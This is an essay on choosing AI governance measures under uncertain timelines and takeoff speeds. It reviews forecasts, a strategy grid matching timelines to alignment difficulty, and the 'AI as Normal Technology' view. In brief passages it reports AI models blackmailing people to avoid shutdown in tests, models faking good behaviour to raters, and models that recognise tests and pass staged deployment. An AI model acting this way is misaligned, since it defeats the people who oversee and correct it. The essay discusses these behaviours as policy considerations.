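# Choosing AI governance measures when the pace of AI progress is uncertain

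## The four measures, the possible trajectories and what forecasts can say

AI governance consists of the laws, public policies and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments have to decide much of it before they know how fast AI will improve, and a measure that helps if progress is slow may do harm if progress is fast.

The release of a model's weights, the numbers set by training, is an example. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer, and can retrain it for purposes the developer never allowed. If progress is slow, publishing the weights of a strong model is mostly beneficial: universities and small firms get a tool they would otherwise have to rent, outside researchers can study how it works, and the leading companies lose some market power. But suppose a government encourages release for these reasons,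 and a model published a year later turns out to be good at designing pathogens. By then there are copies on thousands of machines in dozens of countries, and no court order can recover them. A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them the next year, but publication can't be undone, so it gives up all of what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open.

### Four measures and how long they take

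Antitrust, or competition law and its enforcement, targets monopoly, harmful mergers and agreements between competitors. In AI, its purpose is to keep a few frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) from controlling prices and access, and from gaining political power in the process. The worry has some basis. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, has said in a podcast interview that about a third of the compute (processing power for training and running AI) coming online this year is for two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. But courts are slow. The US Department of Justice sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won a finding of illegal monopoly in August 2024 and got the court's decision on remedies in September 2025. The process took nearly five years, in a market that was changing far more slowly than AI is.

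Open research means publishing methods and results and, in its strongest form, releasing a model's weights, which makes the model "open-weight". It spreads the benefits of AI and lets outsiders check developers' claims. It is also by far the quickest of the four measures. A company can upload a model in an afternoon, and a government that wants more open research can often get it by not restricting it.

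Under staged deployment, a developer releases a system in steps, to more users or with more autonomy each time, and takes each step only if the evidence from the last one is good. Drug trials work roughly this way. The aim is to find faults while few people are exposed to them. A developer can start at its next release without any new law, although each stage needs weeks or months of monitoring to produce useful evidence. Staged deployment governs external release, so it does little about a model that is already dangerous when used inside the company that built it.

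Strict controls are binding limits on AI development: licences for training large models, caps on compute (which regulators often count in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP), a slowdown that outsiders can verify, or a halt. They are meant to prevent a dangerous system from being built before anyone knows how to make it safe. They are probably the hardest of the four measures to introduce quickly and well. Even the EU's AI Act, which is much milder than a cap or a halt, took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. A government with emergency powers might order its own companies to stop within days, but a halt that foreign rivals also observe needs negotiation and inspection, and nobody has done that for AI.

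The measure that could help most against a sudden danger is one governments would have to begin early, when the evidence for it is weakest, while the measure that is hardest to reverse can be carried out in an afternoon.

### Three trajectories, and two separate questions about speed

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes three possible courses of AI progress, which cover most of the range that planners consider. In a slowdown, AI in 2030 outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. With continued progress, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks and beats them in certain domains. In a takeoff, it outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Even in a slowdown, companies would keep finding new uses for the models they already had. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* covers a similar range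 with four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress.

Each trajectory describes AI in a single year, so it does not separate timelines from takeoff speed, which policymakers have to distinguish. Timelines are the number of years until AI reaches a stated level, such as matching human experts at most cognitive work. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

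Progress could come late and fast. Suppose AI stalls for fifteen years, and in 2043 somebody finds a way for AI systems to do the whole job of an AI researcher. The systems design better successors, which do the same in turn, and by 2044 they are far more capable than any person. An observer in 2030 would have correctly recorded a slowdown but learned very little about what was coming. Progress could also come early and slow. AI matches human researchers in 2028, say, but the supply of chips and the time needed for experiments limit further progress, and AI takes another twelve years to become clearly superhuman in every field. If progress is late and fast, a government has plenty of time to prepare but almost none to correct a mistake. If it is early and slow, the government must make its first hard decisions soon, but it can revise them as it sees what happens.

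Researchers also measure takeoff in different units. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, gives two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a "slow" takeoff by Christiano's definition would be extremely rapid by historical standards.

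The two measures can diverge. If AI systems take over AI research, capability could rise sharply inside a laboratory while the wider economy barely changes, because hospitals, factories and ministries take years to reorganise around a new tool. Sarma and colleagues point out that outsiders would then see little until the company decided to deploy. They also describe researchers who doubt that this sharp rise would happen at all. These researchers think a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligent AI, because hardware, data or diminishing returns would limit the speed of progress.

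### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer of ten thousand houses faces risk. It does not know which houses will burn, but it knows roughly how many will, so it can set a premium. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, on the right model or on how to value the outcomes. The Government Office for Science treats AI as a case of deep uncertainty and gives no probabilities for its scenarios. It also holds that collecting more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That is slightly overstated, because evidence about AI keeps arriving, and it led several well-known forecasters to change their minds in the autumn of 2026.

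A small calculation makes the difference plain. Suppose that releasing a model's weights is worth 10 units if later discoveries show it to be harmless and costs 100 if they show it to be dangerous, and that withholding the weights is worth 0 either way. If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected value of release is

10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*,

which is above zero only when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. An official with a trusted value for *p* could stop there. Under deep uncertainty one adviser says 2%, another says 40%, and a third thinks the 100 should be 1,000.

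An official can choose without *p* by keeping the worst regret small. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves on a trajectory and what the best policy for that trajectory would have achieved. Withholding a harmless model has a regret of 10 and releasing a dangerous one has a regret of 100, so a cautious official will withhold. Similarly, planners often look for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across many trajectories even if it is best in none. But minimizing the worst regret still requires somebody to supply the figure of 100, and whoever can describe the most terrible outcome ends up determining the decision. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about arguments from catastrophe in general, which they say can justify almost any amount of precaution if pushed far enough.

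### What the forecasts say

The best-known figure comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The survey covered "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer gave this an even chance of happening by 2047. A year earlier, the median date was 2060.

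Answers in the same survey also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When it asked about "full automation of labor", the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, since an economy takes longer to use a machine than an engineer takes to build it. But AI Impacts defines full automation as the point when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply, so this question is about feasibility too. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task by 2047, it is hard to see why full automation would take until 2116. The likelier explanation is that many respondents had no settled view and were influenced by the wording. Some respondents named the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, while others named the probability for a given year. Framing differences like this one shift the answers by ten to fifteen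 years even when the definition stays the same.

Other methods give earlier dates. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, moved its median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across the board) from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Its questions have to be ones a judge can settle, and Sarma and colleagues think the resulting narrow target probably makes the date earlier. Compute-based models estimate how much processing the human brain does and project when developers will be able to afford a comparable amount. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of this type gave a median of about 2050. With newer trend data, such models centre on about 2030. However, estimates of the brain's processing differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in the biological assumptions can shift the result by decades.

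None of these methods has a track record of forecasting AGI. Because AGI has not arrived, nobody can check whether the people who said 30% were right about 30% of the time. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions, which found nothing to distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. They judge that the shift toward earlier dates is a fairly robust signal but that any particular date is a weak one, which seems right.

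Shorter-range forecasts can now be checked, and their errors were mostly underestimates of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026; it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, conducted more than a year after the one behind the 2047 figure, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class mathematics problem until about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

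Most of the same forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they misjudged how fast capability would grow. This is some evidence for treating capability growth and economic impact as separate questions, though eighteen months is a short test.

### The spread in November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks next year is plausible. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He argues from the example of mathematics, where AI went in about two years from failing at school competitions to settling famous open problems. Mathematicians also want new concepts, which AI has so far rarely supplied, whereas AI companies mostly want recipes that work.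 He therefore expects patient search through well-defined problems, which current models do best, to achieve even more in AI research than it has in mathematics. He also cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to its own use of AI.

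The METR result also led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to revise its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team in the world. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of under 4% to the speed-up that METR's figures imply for November. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. He is now back at 2027 for a comparable milestone. Forecasters should revise on new evidence, but a government that had tied a statute to his median date would have had to rewrite it twice in a year.

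Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is not persuaded. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil traced the dispute to a single mechanism, the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the stock of chips and, roughly, the supply of real data stay fixed, but better AI uses both more efficiently to produce still better AI. The loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, so ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long run is thin and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though this doesn't quite answer Patel's question, since automating all work requires more than matching the best experts. He does expect substantial near-term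 progress, including AI that can fold laundry with a robot's hands at about human speed within the next year.

Christiano's estimate is harder to classify as early or late. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. A person who holds that view thinks it will probably not arrive within the year, but favours a pause anyway.

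### From a forecast to a choice

Governments need to know what would happen with and without a measure, such as a licence requirement, more often than they need a date. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains why this is harder to forecast. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, and it can mislead even when it is accurate. For example, countries might halt AI development mainly after something has gone badly wrong. Halts and disasters would then occur together, and a correct conditional forecast would make halting look dangerous even if it saved lives. A causal forecast has to separate the effect of halting from the effect of whatever prompted it. AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but they did markedly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. No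 study has yet shown how well they handle causal questions.

Forecasts of AI progress also affect that progress. Investors who believe that AGI is near pay for data centres, which speed its arrival. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the number of components on a chip and became a timetable for the whole industry, because firms expected to lose if they fell behind it. The companies that invest most in AI often announce the earliest dates, so their spending does little to confirm those dates independently. Forecasts can also slow progress. Lifland and colleagues use their 2027 forecast to argue for an urgent pause. If they persuade enough people, 2027 will pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or a pause prevented what it predicted.

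Even a perfect forecast would leave the choice open. In the weights example, two officials could agree that the chance of danger is 20% and still decide differently. One puts the damage at 100, gets an expected value of −12 for release and withholds the weights. The other thinks defenders would adapt, puts the damage at 30, gets +2 and publishes them. Sarma and colleagues note that people also disagree because they have different options, work under different constraints and tolerate different amounts of risk. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, the policies that players recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

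By Patel's account, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either one was high enough to require a serious plan. Yet Kokotajlo wants a pause, and Erdil thinks it is too early for one. They also disagreed about how well AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink humans would treat us. Forecasting when such systems will arrive does not settle that question.

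## A grid that matches strategy to timelines and alignment difficulty

A planner who doesn't know how fast AI will improve can still work out which strategy would suit each possibility. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), published by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, does this by matching three strategies to regions of a grid, with timelines on one axis and alignment difficulty on the other. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make highly capable AI reliably act as its developers intend. It affects the choice of strategy because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system that nobody can control.

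### Three strategies in terms of the four measures

Under Cooperative Development, companies in several countries keep building AI under national and international rules. Careful developers try to stay ahead of careless ones and use their lead to build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases, before dangerous capabilities spread. Of the four measures, this strategy relies most on staged deployment, backed by safety testing and outside assessment. Antitrust mostly fits too, since the strategy needs several independent systems so that one failure is not fatal. So does open research on safety and defence, but publishing the weights of the best models does not, because it would let the careless developers catch up.

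Under Strategic Advantage, the United States, alone or with allies, races to build aligned AI first. It nationalises its AI companies in law or in practice, and uses its dominance to keep dangerous AI out of other hands. The government relaxes antitrust rules to concentrate development, and ends open research because rivals would read it. It strictly controls everyone outside the project, through export controls and perhaps cyber operations, while the project itself goes as fast as it can. None of the four measures covers a government deliberately speeding up AI.

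A Global Moratorium is the strongest form of strict controls. Governments jointly cap the compute used for training, or restrict sales of advanced chips, so that nobody develops AI above a certain capability until safety research catches up. Some proposals set a fixed twenty-year period, and others would halt development only once AI showed specific dangerous capabilities. Staged deployment would return when governments lifted the cap.

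### The two scales

The timeline is the number of years until "transformative AI", which Martin and colleagues define as systems that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. A short timeline is under 5 years, a medium one is 5 to 20, and a long one is over 20.

Alignment difficulty runs from 1 to 10 on a scale from an earlier essay, *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level corresponds to a technique that would be enough to solve alignment at that difficulty.

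- **Levels 1–3:** Current methods work if developers apply them carefully. The main one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer.
- **Levels 4–7:** A capable model may have learned to look good to its raters while pursuing something else, so good behaviour proves little. Developers need methods that are still experimental, such as using AI to help people supervise work they could not check alone, or searching a model's internal workings for signs of deception.
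- **Levels 8–10:** Only fundamentally new approaches would work, or nothing would. At level 8, the dangerous behaviour appears too suddenly for experiments to catch it, or appears only after release.

The scale ranks the levels by difficulty but doesn't measure how far apart they are. The essay suggests big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, so an official who thinks levels 2 and 8 are equally likely can't average them and plan for level 5.

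These bands matter a great deal for staged deployment, which works only if early stages are informative about later ones. *How Difficult is AI Alignment*, a 2024 follow-up, treats good scores on truthfulness tests and a high rate of refusing dangerous requests as sufficient evidence at low levels. At higher levels, even long, realistic simulations of deployment combined with checks on the model's internals may give false security. A model at level 6 that recognises a test could pass every stage. Staged deployment therefore depends on assumptions about both alignment and speed.

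### The grid, region by region

In outline, Martin and colleagues favour these strategies:

| Time to transformative AI | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–7 | Levels 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely short (about 3 years or less) | Moratorium | Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Short (under 5 years) | Strategic Advantage | Strategic Advantage or Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Medium (5–20 years) | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development, with a case for Strategic Advantage at levels 5–6 | Moratorium, especially under 10 years |
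| Long (over 20 years) | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |

On long timelines, cooperation is the best strategy at every level of alignment difficulty. Twenty years gives regulators time to learn and researchers time to find safer ways of building AI. It also gives defences time to spread. Defence takes longer than attack because one person with a mature tool can attack, while thousands of hospitals and power companies have to adopt protection. The other strategies would come too early. A race would speed AI up and provoke rivals without securing a lasting lead, and a moratorium would give up benefits and use up political support long before the danger arrives.

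On medium timelines, the authors still prefer cooperation when alignment is easy. At moderate difficulty, they doubt that ordinary technology regulation is enough, because models may fake good behaviour and regulators would have to act quickly on ambiguous evidence. Around levels 5 and 6, they see a case for nationalising development, since a single project can put as much effort into alignment as it likes, while a regulator has to make many companies equally rigorous. But they concede that a project in a race is under pressure to cut safety work, and that this pressure does more harm as alignment gets harder, which weakens the case for a race at these levels.

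Short timelines remove the conditions for cooperation. Defences have no time to spread, and inspections and treaties take years to set up. Governments are also more tempted to defect, because they have much more to lose by waiting if they expect a decisive technology in three years rather than thirty. If alignment is easy, whoever wins the race can control the result and use it to prevent misuse, so Martin and colleagues favour Strategic Advantage. If alignment is very hard, they favour a moratorium, because the contest becomes a "suicide race" in which it doesn't matter who finishes first.

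If timelines are extremely short (their example is 2027), they lean towards a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because the world would otherwise have almost no time to adapt before facing misuse, war and social disruption.

When alignment is easy, the grid's strategy changes from cooperation to a race as timelines shorten, and then to a moratorium as they shorten further. This is a problem for anyone who sets policy by forecasts. If alignment is easy, and Daniel Kokotajlo's milestones are a close enough match for transformative AI, a government following his changing dates would have gone from a moratorium to a race and back within about a year. Martin and colleagues consider moving from a race to a moratorium far harder than leaving Cooperative Development, because a race destroys the trust that a moratorium needs.

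### When takeoff outruns diffusion

A further variable behind the timeline axis is how fast AI improves compared with how fast it spreads through copying, leaks, theft and open release. Suppose one country is six months ahead of a rival. Its systems are about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's if capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. But if the rival can copy each advance within a month, the gap is never much more than a factor of two, even with monthly doubling.

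When takeoff is fast and diffusion is slow, the leader may gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. Governments can foresee this, so each has a reason to race before the gap opens, which makes binding international agreements both more necessary and harder to reach. When diffusion keeps pace with takeoff, followers can catch up, and Martin and colleagues think ordinary deterrence might keep the peace without strong agreements.

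In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh finds similar conditions for a different set of plans. One country can dominate only if it has a large lead or takeoff is steep, and only if its secrets don't spread. Society-wide defences need a gradual takeoff and work better when AI spreads quickly. Open research thus reduces the pressure to race by narrowing the leader's advantage, but it also gives attackers the same tools as everyone else.

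Martin and colleagues leave takeoff speed off the grid because they expect takeoff to be slower the later advanced AI arrives. But a sudden takeoff could also follow a twenty-five-year stall. That case would fall in the bottom row, where they favour cooperation however difficult alignment is. They could answer that governments would have had twenty-five years to prepare, but it is doubtful that governments would use that time if nothing prompted them to.

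### How much weight the cells can bear

The cells record the judgements of Martin and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and talked to experts. They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe under each strategy, and they drew the boundary between a race and a moratorium without an experiment or data set. Parikh's partial agreement is weak support because it also comes from reasoning about conditions rather than from measurement.

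They also assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle. Outside the grid, they rank the strategies by how easily advocates could get governments to adopt them, with cooperation first, Strategic Advantage second and a moratorium last. Yet the moratorium fills the top row, where there is least time to negotiate one. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a moratorium responds to fast takeoff but needs time for consensus and enforcement. They suggest agreeing in advance on triggers that would bring it into force. This helps only if governments start negotiating while they still appear to be in a lower row.

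Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that society's lack of readiness is perhaps the best argument for a pause. But he thinks a pause is not feasible and doubts that governments would use the time well.

A third assumption is that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between the strategies. Martin and colleagues call this unrealistic but make it to isolate the effect of the two variables. So for someone who thinks a race would probably end in war, the grid supports opposing a race somewhat less when timelines are short and alignment is easy, but not switching to Strategic Advantage.

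Katzke, one of the three authors, has since given reasons to start far from indifferent. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack before anyone gets it, and a rushed project is more likely to lose control of what it builds. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will hold back too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Reliable inspection could therefore be enough to stop the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. If these arguments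 are right, Strategic Advantage should fill fewer cells of the grid, though they don't establish which strategy should replace it.

### A modest chance that alignment is hard

A commenter on the analysis objected to the left-hand column, arguing that cooperation and racing are the right choices there only for someone almost certain that alignment is easy. The commenter preferred a moratorium if there is even a modest chance that alignment is hard, because misaligned AI would do so much more damage than a delay.

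Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned AI would do 1,000 units of harm and a moratorium would do 10 by delaying benefits. If *q* is the probability that alignment is too hard to solve in time, going ahead does 1,000*q* units of harm on average, so a moratorium is better whenever *q* is above 1%.

That assumes the moratorium works. One of the authors replied that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome of all if alignment is solvable, since it would slow the careful developers, who might have built defences, while others caught up. Let the attempt succeed with probability *s*, and let a failed attempt add 50 to the expected loss. Trying is then better than going ahead only if

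*q* > 0.01 + 0.05 × (1 − *s*)/*s*.

With an even chance of success, the threshold rises from 1% to 6%. With one chance in ten, it rises to 46%.

A moratorium could also become permanent, an exception that the reader who raised the objection allowed for. If a moratorium that works has a 5% chance of becoming permanent, and losing the benefits of AI forever also counts as 1,000, the threshold is again about 6%, even with perfect enforcement. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a successful global pause is unlikely, and that the institutions needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

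The objection still partly holds. The author conceded that a full calculation, with probabilities for every cell, would probably favour a moratorium more than the grid does, especially for someone who takes short timelines or hard alignment seriously. The figure of 50 also needs care, because a campaign for a moratorium that governments ignore does little damage. The large losses come from a moratorium that binds some developers and not others, so much of the disagreement is about enforcement. Another reader expected a cap on large training runs to delay dangerous models by a year or two at best, because better algorithms would soon let small computers train them.

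### Not knowing the cell

Using the grid requires knowing both the row (timelines) and the column (alignment difficulty). Forecasters disagree about the row by more than a decade, and the column is at least as uncertain. Early in 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic reported in *Alignment is not solved* that simple interventions had made models much better behaved over the previous year. In tests of Anthropic's models, one kind of misconduct, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, had fallen to essentially zero. That points towards the easy end, but Leike added that people could still read and understand what these models produced, and that nobody had solved the problem for models whose work people can't follow. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, thinks current models are quite well aligned too, but he argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that little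 evidence so far rules out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme. Good behaviour today is consistent with level 2, but also with level 6 if models are not yet capable enough for the trouble to start.

When there is uncertainty, Martin and colleagues suggest defaulting to Cooperative Development where circumstances allow, because it is the easiest strategy to leave. Regulators can tighten its rules step by step into a moratorium, or a government can take over the companies. Leaving a moratorium is riskier. If chips keep improving while frontier research stops, lifting the moratorium could release several years of progress at once, which researchers call a hardware overhang. This flexibility is a good reason to default to cooperation, but it helps only if there is time to change strategy. A government that defaults to cooperation and learns two years before transformative AI that alignment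 is very hard would still have to negotiate a moratorium from the beginning.

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, also from Convergence Analysis, recommends evaluating each strategy across several plausible futures. That requires a score for every strategy in every cell, including those where it is the wrong choice. The grid shows only the preferred strategy in each cell, so a reader can't tell from it whether cooperating when a moratorium was needed would be a worse mistake than halting when cooperation would have been enough.

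## Policy for slow diffusion: "AI as Normal Technology"

The grid makes strategy depend on how soon AI reaches a given level and how hard it is to align. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should pay more attention to what happens after a capability exists. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform society over decades even if models improve quickly, because people and institutions adapt slowly.

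"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" is a slightly misleading word. The paper expects AI to matter a great deal and capabilities to keep rising indefinitely. Its policy assumes continued progress with slow diffusion, so a disappointing new model is not evidence for that view. The paper describes this future as a median expectation and attaches no probabilities to it.

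### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a research advance to a changed society into four stages: methods, applications, adoption and institutional change. In a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gave an example of each. A large language model is a method, and a code editor built around it is an application. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and society eventually adapts, perhaps to software tailored to each person.

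Methods can improve fastest. "AI as Normal Technology" describes limits on their progress too, such as researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas (the field sidelined neural networks for decades), but its argument doesn't depend on these limits.

Applications take longer to develop where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. This took over two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until those already there had driven safely. Applications also take longer because much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a model can't learn it by reading.

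Adoption is slower than the number of users suggests. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The lag is much longer where decisions have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier catalogued about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as their risk of committing a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution is reasonable. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied partly on doctors having already recognized the condition.

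Institutions change slowest of all. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station opened. Factories gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines, and the owners then had to change how they hired, trained and managed people.

A better model does little to shorten the later stages. If a hospital needs three years to change its procedures and retrain its staff, it will still need most of that time even if the model becomes ten times as capable. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments have many chances to shape AI's effects after it is built, and can worry less about how fast developers build it.

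### Defences downstream of the model

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Most of the defences are downstream of the model, where someone would try to use it for harm. For example, a fraudster might ask a model for a persuasive email. The model cannot distinguish fraud from marketing, because the difference lies in how the email is used. Training the model to refuse would block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent defence is screening orders for dangerous materials.

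Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open models because, when many services depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them. In the 2000s, worms spread in much the same way through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. On this view, antitrust and open research are safety measures as well as economic ones.

"AI as Normal Technology" rejects most nonproliferation measures, which are strict limits on who may obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models, export controls and bans on open weights. It argues that enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. It also argues that criminals would ignore the licences, and that only staff at a few companies would have the access that safety research needs. Its liberal objection is that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs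 that reasonable people can reject. The US government's choice to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them fits this view.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to deploy AI in stages even if no policy requires it. They argue that a system that takes orders too literally would fail at a minor job long before anyone trusted it with a major one. Staged deployment works only if alignment is easy enough for good behaviour in the early stages to be evidence of good behaviour later. Narayanan and Kapoor know that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem". They may be right, but they are assuming that alignment is fairly easy (a column of the grid) as well as that diffusion is slow (a row).

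### When compromise makes things worse

Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise is unlikely to work for an official who is unsure which view is right. One such compromise would be to license a handful of companies to train frontier models. Containing a superintelligence requires central control over AI, but good tools must be widely available to protect people from fraudsters, saboteurs and monopolists. Licensing would remove defences that are needed if change is slow, and it might still be too weak to stop a takeoff.

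Whether a compromise fails depends on how its costs and benefits grow as it gets stricter. Suppose, for illustration, that the losses look like this:

| Policy | Loss if diffusion is slow | Loss in a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | 0 | 100 |
| Partial restriction | 15 | 95 |
| Strict controls that work | 20 | 20 |

Partial restriction does most of the economic damage, since a few licences are enough to concentrate the market. It prevents little of the harm from a takeoff, since one leaked or unlicensed model may be enough to cause it. With these figures, it is not the best choice at any probability of a takeoff. It could be the best choice at some probabilities only if it brought the takeoff loss below 40.

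Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the bottom row, because they doubt that strict controls can work. Without that row, partial restriction beats open access only if the chance of a takeoff is above 75%. They would also object to the exercise, because they regard probabilities of AI catastrophe as personal judgements that vary by orders of magnitude.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues persuasively against restricting who may hold a model, but its argument is weaker against delaying a model's release. A three-month delay concentrates the market much less than a licensing requirement does, and it could considerably reduce the damage from attacks if defenders used the time to repair their systems.

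### Policies that help under either view

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend starting with policies that would do good no matter who is right, rather than seeking a compromise. These include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, transparency rules for developers, and more technical expertise in government. They also include help for defenders who want to use AI, and support for institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press.

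"AI as Normal Technology" puts competition, open model releases and a diversity of regulators in a separate group, because these measures help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends that governments pursue them cautiously for now and become more prepared to change course.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls policies that help whether AI progress is fast or slow "no regret". That term goes too far. Whistleblower protection does some good in a takeoff, but a government that relied on such measures alone could still deeply regret not having done more. These policies are worth having at any pace of progress, but what else to do remains an open question.

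"AI as Normal Technology" also recommends that governments work to reduce uncertainty. They should fund research into how criminals actually use AI, and tell researchers what evidence would be useful, such as estimates of the extra risk from open-weight models. They should also count the evidence a policy produces among its benefits. This can favour either open or closed models, since open weights let outsiders study a model, while a closed model lets its developer monitor how people use it.

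"AI as Normal Technology" compares catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment is similarly speculative, in that research might show it to be zero. But AI researchers can't count on having what the astronomers had, which was a known date for the possible impact and seven years to take measurements.

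### Software as a test case

If later stages hold back earlier ones, the effect should be visible in software, where workers adopted AI early and heavily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

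Developers who used everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of code changes. They worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases of finished software. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps grew but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

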